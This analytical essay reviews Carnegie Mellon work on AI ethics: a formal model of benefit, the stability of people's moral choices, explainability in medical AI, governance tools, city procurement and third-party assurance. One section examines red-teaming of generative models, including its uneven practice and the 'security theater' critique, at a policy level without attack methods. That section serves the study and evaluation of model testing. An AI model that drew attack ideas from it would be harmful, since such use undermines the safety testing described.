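- Condition 1: if *R* contained at least one option, *R*′ must contain at least one too.
- Condition 2: for every *b* in *M*, there is some *b*′ in *Q*′ with *v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*), meaning at least as good on every goal.

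Both are necessary, and meeting them does not guarantee that an interaction is permissible. For meaningful benefit, either of two conditions is sufficient:

- Real freedom: for every *b* in *R* there is a *b*′ in *R*′ that is at least as good for basic capabilities, and for at least one *b* there is a *b*′ that is strictly better.
- Life plans: for every *b* in *M* there is a *b*′ in *Q*′ with *v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*), and for at least one *b* there is a *b*′ that beats it.

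Anything less is a weak benefit at most. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives its owner a new option, but for many people it doesn't improve their basic capabilities or help them carry out their plans.

Some invented scores show how the tests work. Suppose that Ruth has two goals, eating with friends and keeping her privacy, and that all her options are above the basic minimum.

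| Option | Meals with friends | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Cook at home unaided | 4 | 9 |
| Live on ready meals | 2 | 9 |
| Move in with her son | 9 | 2 |
| Use an assistant that keeps her data private | 8 | 9 |
| Use an assistant that reports to her son | 8 | 5 |

Before any assistant is available, *M* contains cooking unaided and moving in with her son. Ready meals are excluded because cooking unaided is better on one goal and equal on the other. The private assistant beats cooking unaided and takes nothing away, so it is a meaningful benefit. The reporting assistant beats neither option in *M*. If Ruth can leave it switched off, it meets Condition 2 but does not count as a benefit to her life plan. If she can no longer live at home without it, she has lost an option with a privacy score of 9 and gained nothing that matches it, which violates Condition 2.

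The real-freedom test in the 2023 version has a gap. London and Heidari write that the most significant benefits lift people above a minimum they could not reach before. But *R* is empty for anyone who cannot reach that minimum, and the test requires an improvement on some option already in *R*. A system that rescued people from a collapsed building could therefore fail the test. Counting a change from an empty *R* to a non-empty one as a benefit would easily fix this, but the gap matters in a paper whose main contributions include formal precision.

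### Five ways to fail Ruth

Interfering with a competent adult for her own good is sometimes justified. London and Heidari give the example of someone who drags a distracted friend off the wrong train. They set four conditions: the person who steps in knows what the other person would choose on reflection, the other person lacks a relevant fact, there is no way to tell them in time, and the burden of the interference does not outweigh what they stand to lose without it. Ruth might also arrange the interference herself, by setting her assistant to cut off scam calls.

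Now suppose Ruth's son buys the reporting assistant because he cares about her safety, although she cares more about privacy. This is unjustified paternalism, because Ruth is not missing any fact and he could have talked to her.

If she refuses and he threatens to stop helping with her bills, he is using coercion, which means getting someone to comply by threatening to make them worse off without any right to do so. If he tells her the device only reads out recipes, he is deceiving her. This changes what she knows about her options, and she may accept an arrangement she would otherwise have turned down.

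Exploitation has a different motive, which is someone else's material gain. If the manufacturer earns a commission on expensive groceries, for example, it might design the assistant to steer Ruth towards them, regardless of her life plan. Exploitation can involve threats or lies, but an unfair deal that she accepts with full information may also be exploitative.

Domination can serve goals other than money. Whoever controls the assistant might choose the news it reads to Ruth to get her to support a political movement, regardless of her own values. London and Heidari treat all the other failures as forms of domination, which they define as disregard for a person's life plan. That fits the manufacturer better than the son, since a paternalistic relative may have misjudged the plan rather than disregarded it.

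The formal conditions handle some of these failures better than others. Coercion and deception usually take away something that Ruth values, and so violate Condition 2. An unfair offer only adds an option. London and Heidari say that such an offer violates Condition 1, because the capability for affiliation includes being treated as an equal. Yet if Ruth can decline the offer and live as before, *R* still contains her old options and Condition 1 holds. Explaining what is wrong with such a deal seems to require a separate theory of fairness.

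### Can one number measure a life?

Researchers in ethics and AI often represent well-being as utility, a single number. London and Heidari object that this assumes every part of a life fits on one scale and that making people trade one part against another is not wrong in itself. Some followers of Kant hold that respect for people rules out treating certain interests as exchangeable for others. The list of scores in *v* avoids both assumptions. It also covers anyone whose values fit on one scale, because a list can have a single entry.

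A consequentialist, who judges actions by how much good they do, could reply that Ruth already has to weigh meals against privacy when she decides whether to switch on the reporting assistant. If she decides that the meals are worth the loss of privacy, the device has improved her life by her own standards, and the life-plan test misses this. Utility can represent which life she prefers overall and need not mean money. London and Heidari also weigh one thing against another when they ask whether the burden of a paternalistic act outweighs what the person stands to lose.

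They could answer that comparing two things in one case does not commit anyone to a scale for the whole of life. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it does not help with products that serve one goal at the expense of another, as most products probably do.

The model also applies to only one person at a time. If two people want the last place in a care home, giving it to one may close off the other's best option. London and Heidari leave such conflicts to a theory of justice.

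### Learning what people value

London and Heidari offer the model as a shared dictionary for ethicists and engineers. They say they do not intend developers to turn the conditions into code and automate compliance. In 2024 they were planning workshops to apply the model to AI projects and measure whether it helped. It works well as a dictionary because it separates wrongs that researchers often group under "bias" and requires developers to say whether a product helps with something important or is merely convenient.

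Applying it to a real person is harder, because someone has to find out that person's life plan. London told Carnegie Mellon that developers without a good account of the human good tend to use a proxy. One common proxy is people's choices, which researchers collect and train a system to predict.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady such choices are. Heidari was one of the seven authors, most of whom work at Duke University. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features:

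- child dependents, past violent crimes, and alcohol consumption before diagnosis;
- years on the waiting list, and expected working hours after the transplant;
- obesity, years of life gained, and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. In one easy comparison, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second 10, but the second did better on all seven other features. In the hardest comparisons, each patient did better on four features.

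The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, out of a possible maximum of 50%. They were less consistent when they found the choice hard and when they considered more features, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues had already studied this kind of instability in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), but with fewer than 50 people in each study.

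The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted a lot than for people who were steady on both. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict inconsistent answers. In three of four tests, errors for the unsteady group also grew with the number of questions since training, which is more worrying for anyone who trains a system once and then leaves it alone.

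It is hard to know which of a person's answers a system should follow. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot settle this from choices alone and also need to ask for reasons. In London and Heidari's terms, the data do not separate considered values from passing preferences. Interviews might separate them, but would be slow for a product with millions of users. Some of the same researchers interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025).

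The experiment lasted little more than a week even for participants who finished all five sessions, so it is better evidence about wavering than about lasting moral change. The choices were also hypothetical, and doctors who allocate real kidneys may choose more consistently.

### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

People agree more about what benefit means in medicine, since most patients want to recover. The dispute is over whether doctors must understand a system before they use it. Deep learning systems find patterns in large datasets, and even their designers often cannot say why a system gave a particular answer. Some critics therefore wanted medicine to use simpler models, even if they were less accurate. London argued in 2019 in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, that proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

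London replied that doctors have always relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument, because it holds AI to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions.

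He also reinterpreted a well-known case in which a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London pointed out that the network was right about the risk under normal care, and would mislead only if a hospital used it to decide who needed care. Without evidence of some offsetting benefit to patients, he wrote, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". He proposed approving each system for specific tasks, as regulators do with drugs, and testing it on those tasks.

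In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) object that an accurate system does not necessarily make patients healthier. Doctors have to act on its output, and experts often reject advice from a system they find opaque, so a less accurate system that doctors understand could do more good. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can often match complex ones, in which case hospitals may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

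The objection is right about accuracy measured in a laboratory, but London's 2019 essay had already called for trials that compare a system with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Such a trial would show if doctors ignored the system. The objection is stronger before a trial, when developers decide which kind of system to build, and in hospitals whose staff differ from those in the trial. A doctor facing an unusual patient may also want reasons to help spot a mistake, even if the system does well on average.

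*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, with London as the leading figure on one side and the philosopher Luciano Floridi on the other. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) comes close to London's position, arguing that people can trust a model they cannot explain if there are good reasons to accept its results.

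London's later remarks put more weight on benefit than on accuracy. In 2024 he warned that a system can do well on the proxy measure its developers chose and still bring users only trivial benefits, or harm them. He made a similar point about software that predicts suicide in a newspaper comment, which Carnegie Mellon University reproduces without a date. He said that too many false alarms could stigmatise people who were never at risk, and that people the software flags should get more help, not punishment.

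## How AI systems should be tested and vetted

Organisations that want to check an AI system can choose from many checklists, templates and software packages. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 226 of them. Heidari and Forlizzi, colleagues from the Responsible AI Initiative, were two of the four authors. The team searched academic databases and added tools from five earlier reviews. They kept tools with concrete instructions for a recognisable user or stage of development, such as a form for recording how a dataset was collected. They left out abstract principles, tools for governments, and tools that suit only one type of model.

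The researchers sorted the tools by whose work each one addresses. Leaders set an organisation's goals, designers turn the goals into a technical problem, developers prepare data and train the model, and deployers pilot and install it. End-users work with its output, and affected communities live with the results. The team also sorted the tools by stage of development, and checked whether the creators reported any test of the tool itself. Only 82 tools, or 36.3%, passed that check. (The paper counts 151 untested tools, but its own total and percentages imply 144.)

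| Stage | What happens | Share of the 82 tested tools that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | Deciding what problem to solve and whether AI would help | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | Turning the goal into technical choices | 32.9% |
| Data collection | Choosing, sampling and labelling data | 50.0% |
| Data processing | Cleaning and preparing the data | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | Choosing and training the model | 59.8% |
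| Testing | Checking that the system runs correctly | 47.6% |
| Validation | Judging whether it is good enough to use | 51.2% |
| Deployment | Fitting it into a larger decision process | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | Watching how it performs over time | 26.8% |

The tools also focus mainly on technical staff. Developers' work features in 78% of the tested tools, leaders' in 18.3%, end-users' in 11% and affected communities' in 9.8%. None of the tested tools gives end-users a say in whether a system is worth building, and only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, gives affected communities a say. That decision comes at the start of a project, when London and Heidari's question about whether a system benefits anyone ought to come up. Many of the other tools for these two groups concern monitoring, by which time the harm may already have happened.

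The researchers counted a hypothetical case study as a test, so the number of tools with evidence of success in a real organisation must be well below 82. Because the review relied on published work, it also provides little information about procedures that companies keep private.

### Red-teaming and "security theater"

In 2023 policymakers settled on red-teaming as a main way to check generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. President Biden's executive order of 30 October mentioned red-teaming eight times and required the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance on AI risk, to produce guidelines for it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), Heidari and her four co-authors pointed out that the order's definition left the practical questions open, including who should do the testing and what should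 happen to the results.

They looked for public accounts of red-teaming and found six cases. Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested Gopher, and Anthropic tested two versions of Claude. In the sixth case, visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON tried out models from several companies. All of these systems are now old, so the cases record early practice.

The companies meant very different things by red-teaming. Some hired experts and gave them a lot of time, and two reported six or seven months of testing before release. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. In other exercises, language models did the testing. A few teams had a definite target, such as risks to national security, but most looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Developers hoped that a broad brief would produce a wide search, but testers with little time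 kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce and may not have tried harder ones.

Disclosure was just as uneven. Specific harmful outputs were published in only three of the six cases. One release included all 38,961 of the testers' attempts, while the other two gave examples. Nobody published the full cost. Companies often did not explain how they fixed the problems testers found. Every exercise turned up problems, but none led a company to hold back its model.

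Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and sorted them by type of risk. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what counts as harmful, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if everyone agrees, as with leaks of private data. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones, while 14 covered both and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong because it takes attention away from outputs that are unacceptable in any context. But the two types are hard to separate. They classify phishing emails as consentive, yet companies write mock ones to train their staff. Disagreement about a harm can also be a reason to study it more.

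Feffer and colleagues conclude from these findings that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on" security theater, meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. If the goal is vague, nobody can say whether a test succeeded. If what testers find depends on their time and background, a clean result in one area may only mean that nobody looked there. Outsiders could allow for this if they knew what the testers had tried, but companies often withhold that information. Without a stated plan for fixing problems, a company can announce that it has red-teamed a model and do nothing more.

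The evidence supports this criticism of how companies and regulators used the term, but it does not show that the tests were useless. The paper says that in every case red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and that companies may do good work they never publish.

Their remedy is a bank of questions for anyone planning a test:

- **Before:** Which version of the system is under test, and what safeguards does it already have? What is the team looking for, and how much risk is acceptable? What would count as success? Who is on the team, and what might they overlook?
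- **During:** How much time, computing power and access do the testers have, and does this match what a real adversary would have? What instructions do they receive?
- **After:** Who may read the report, and what justifies withholding any of it? What did the test cost? Who must fix the problems, and how will anyone know that the fix works?

The question about acceptable risk may be the most useful, because a company that answers it in advance commits itself to a standard its model could fail. Feffer and colleagues left the evaluation of the question bank to later work, so at publication it was untested, like most governance tools.

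### The 2024 workshop and the NIST guidelines

The K&L Gates Initiative and CMU's Block Center held a workshop in late February 2024 to help NIST with its task. (CMU's event page is headed 23 February 2025, but its text says 2024.) Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a white paper from the following month, summarises the workshop. Elham Tabassi of NIST explained what the executive order required. Heidari presented the six cases and a shorter version of the question bank. She also raised the questions of who can verify the report after a test and whether a "blue team" will work on defences against the problems found.

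Speakers from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the model-sharing company Hugging Face joined academics on three panels. One proposal was an organisation to collect reports of AI failures, as the Computer Emergency Response Team does for computer security. The participants agreed that testers should examine the whole system in which a model operates, which is a step towards sociotechnical evaluation. They also wanted a working definition of red-teaming, shared standards and more thought about who is on the team, and they expected markets and regulation to affect how companies red-team. Few people would disagree with these broad conclusions, but a tester would need far more detail.

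NIST met its deadline of 26 July 2024 with a draft on a narrower subject. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* describes the draft as voluntary advice for developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models, for example to make biological weapons. NIST released a second draft on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft took account of comments from more than 70 experts and added an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk.

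Five days later President Trump revoked the executive order, as the law firm Wiley reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). NIST kept accepting comments until 15 March, but does not appear to have published a final version. In November 2026 it was seeking comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) NIST's announcements of the two misuse drafts do not mention the CMU workshop, so it is hard to know whether the workshop had any influence.

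### Two replies to the criticism

Microsoft's testers gave a more confident account in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). They begin with what a product can do, where people will use it and what harm could result, and work backwards from there. They record who might cause the harm, which weakness makes it possible and what the effect would be. They use software to test more widely, but rely on people to judge matters such as how a chatbot should respond to a user in distress. They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which scores models on a fixed set of questions, and say the work of securing a system is never finished.

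This addresses the complaint about vague goals fairly well. It does less about disclosure, because Microsoft was reporting on its own products and described only five cases out of more than 100. Readers learn how the team thinks, but not how often it found serious problems or whether the company fixed them.

Heidari, Feffer, Sinha and four other researchers took a different approach in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), arguing that AI red-teaming should be treated as a branch of the older practice of red-teaming in cybersecurity, where a team imitates a realistic attacker under rules agreed in advance. Those rules make both sides accountable, and security teams already have tools for repeating a test. AI specialists would contribute knowledge of new kinds of failure, including flaws that no software patch can remove.

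The 2025 paper supplies some of the structure that Feffer and colleagues found missing in 2024. The cybersecurity model fits best where there is an attacker. A hiring system can treat women unfairly without anyone attacking it, and detecting that takes other methods, such as the fairness tests in Heidari's earlier work. Feffer and colleagues had already argued that red-teaming should be one of several methods, alongside audits and impact assessments.

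### How cities buy AI

Most public agencies cannot run tests like Microsoft's, because they buy their AI from private companies and often see little of how it works. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues, including Heidari, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves.

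For a large purchase, a city typically publishes its requirements and invites proposals. In one city, a group of about ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then chose three companies to give demonstrations. The city then signs a contract with the winner. Officials have several chances to ask about accuracy or bias during this process, but the most important evidence comes too late, because cities generally had to sign before they could use the product. Some employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One city was struggling to reach its supplier when it discovered that its contract allowed five support calls.

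Many AI tools never go through this process. Cities let employees make small purchases with a government card because they assume cheap things carry little risk. That assumption is reasonable for pencils, but a free transcription tool may pass residents' private information to the company behind it. Free chatbots, low-cost subscriptions and donated software can all bypass the process this way, and in some cities the technology department does not find out until later. A city can also join a contract that another government has negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.

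Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review that could cover free and cheap products as well. This worked best where every purchase already passed through one central system. Elsewhere, reviewers depended on colleagues to tell them about purchases. Johnson and colleagues also found that cities with privacy or surveillance rules asked companies harder questions, while employees in cities without them spoke more favorably about AI for policing.

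Even a well-placed reviewer has to know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the seller whether it might give residents false information. Johnson and colleagues identified this lack of knowledge as one of three unsolved problems, along with cities' weak bargaining position and uncertainty over who should monitor a system once it is running.

Johnson and colleagues found the cities through professional contacts, and large cities were over-represented. Participants from smaller cities felt less prepared, so American local governments as a whole are probably less prepared than the study suggests.

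### What companies say about their own products

Several of the cities had borrowed questions from the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI to governments. The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of state and local governments, wrote it so that buyers could learn about a product's training data, performance and risks. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from companies and ten from public agencies.

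Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Companies did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score for describing their training data. One wrote only that it used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. None of the companies that reported figures had tested their product on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare it with a rival's.

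The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and some companies treated theirs as an advertisement. They also worried that competitors would read it or obtain it through public records laws. Others could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it. A stricter form would not help with that last problem unless the original developer also disclosed more.

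The scores measure how much a company wrote, not whether it was true, so even top marks on every item would leave a buyer with unverified claims. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. They see more value in using the FactSheet to start a conversation in which an official can follow up on vague answers. That is sensible for a city with a privacy office and trained reviewers, but the earlier study found officials who did not know what to ask, and a vague answer would not help them much. The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in its meetings, which gave them good access and perhaps also a reason to look for a use for the form.

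### Bringing in an outsider

If sellers have reasons to say little about their AI systems and buyers lack the expertise to evaluate them, an independent party could check them instead. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, including senior authors Heidari and Ghani, designed a procedure for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They took the word "assurance" from accounting, where an audit checks whether a company's records are accurate, while assurance also covers the process that produced them. They intend the procedure to help a team improve its system during development, whereas audits usually look for violations afterwards.

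The procedure has four steps:

1. The assessor identifies the people in each of the six roles from the 2025 review of governance tools, from leaders to affected communities.
2. The assessor interviews them about each stage of development and collects the data, code, models and documents.
3. For each stage, the assessor grades both the process and its outcome as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. A team is lagging, for example, if it never considered how people do the task without AI.
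4. The assessor writes a report with recommendations and gives the system one of four overall grades. The lowest means that the organisation did not provide enough access for a judgement, and the highest that the system meets best practice.

Giving poor access a grade of its own is a good idea, because a company cannot then avoid a bad result by withholding information.

Two members of the research team tried the procedure on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already abandoned. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the idea was feasible. One employee described "building something that no one was asking for". The second tool, which was still being tested, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The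 team interviewed seven people about it, one of whom wanted to know how the model affected those seeking housing but had no way to find out.

The researchers also gave six specialists a ten-minute presentation of the procedure and asked for their opinions. Most found it clear and comprehensive. One thought it too general, and another said it suited general-purpose AI less well. Several wanted changes for companies that build on someone else's model, as many sellers to governments do.

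The trial shows little more than that an assessor can carry out the interviews and learn something useful from them. The team did not collect the data, performance results or documents that the second step requires, so they could not properly test the half of the grading that concerns outcomes. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They had also used the first system to develop the grading scheme, which makes it a poor test of the scheme, and they were assessing their own invention. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the evidence exploratory. A stronger study would have outside assessors follow several systems for years and compare them with similar systems that had no assessment.

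The pilots are reasonable evidence for starting early. If an assessor had spoken to the document tool's intended users before anyone built it, the firm might have avoided the expense. In both organisations, some staff had also left, and those who remained struggled to recall why the team had made certain choices.

Getting companies to agree to outside assurance may be the hardest part. One of the specialists could not imagine any organisation they had worked with accepting it. Cost is one obstacle, and companies also tend to trust internal teams who already know the business. The accounting firm PwC helped fund the research, and firms like it could gain if outside assurance became routine. Voluntary interest was not enough to persuade companies, but political pressure may now be doing so. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six AI companies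 had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Most of them build general-purpose systems, for which the CMU procedure is least developed.
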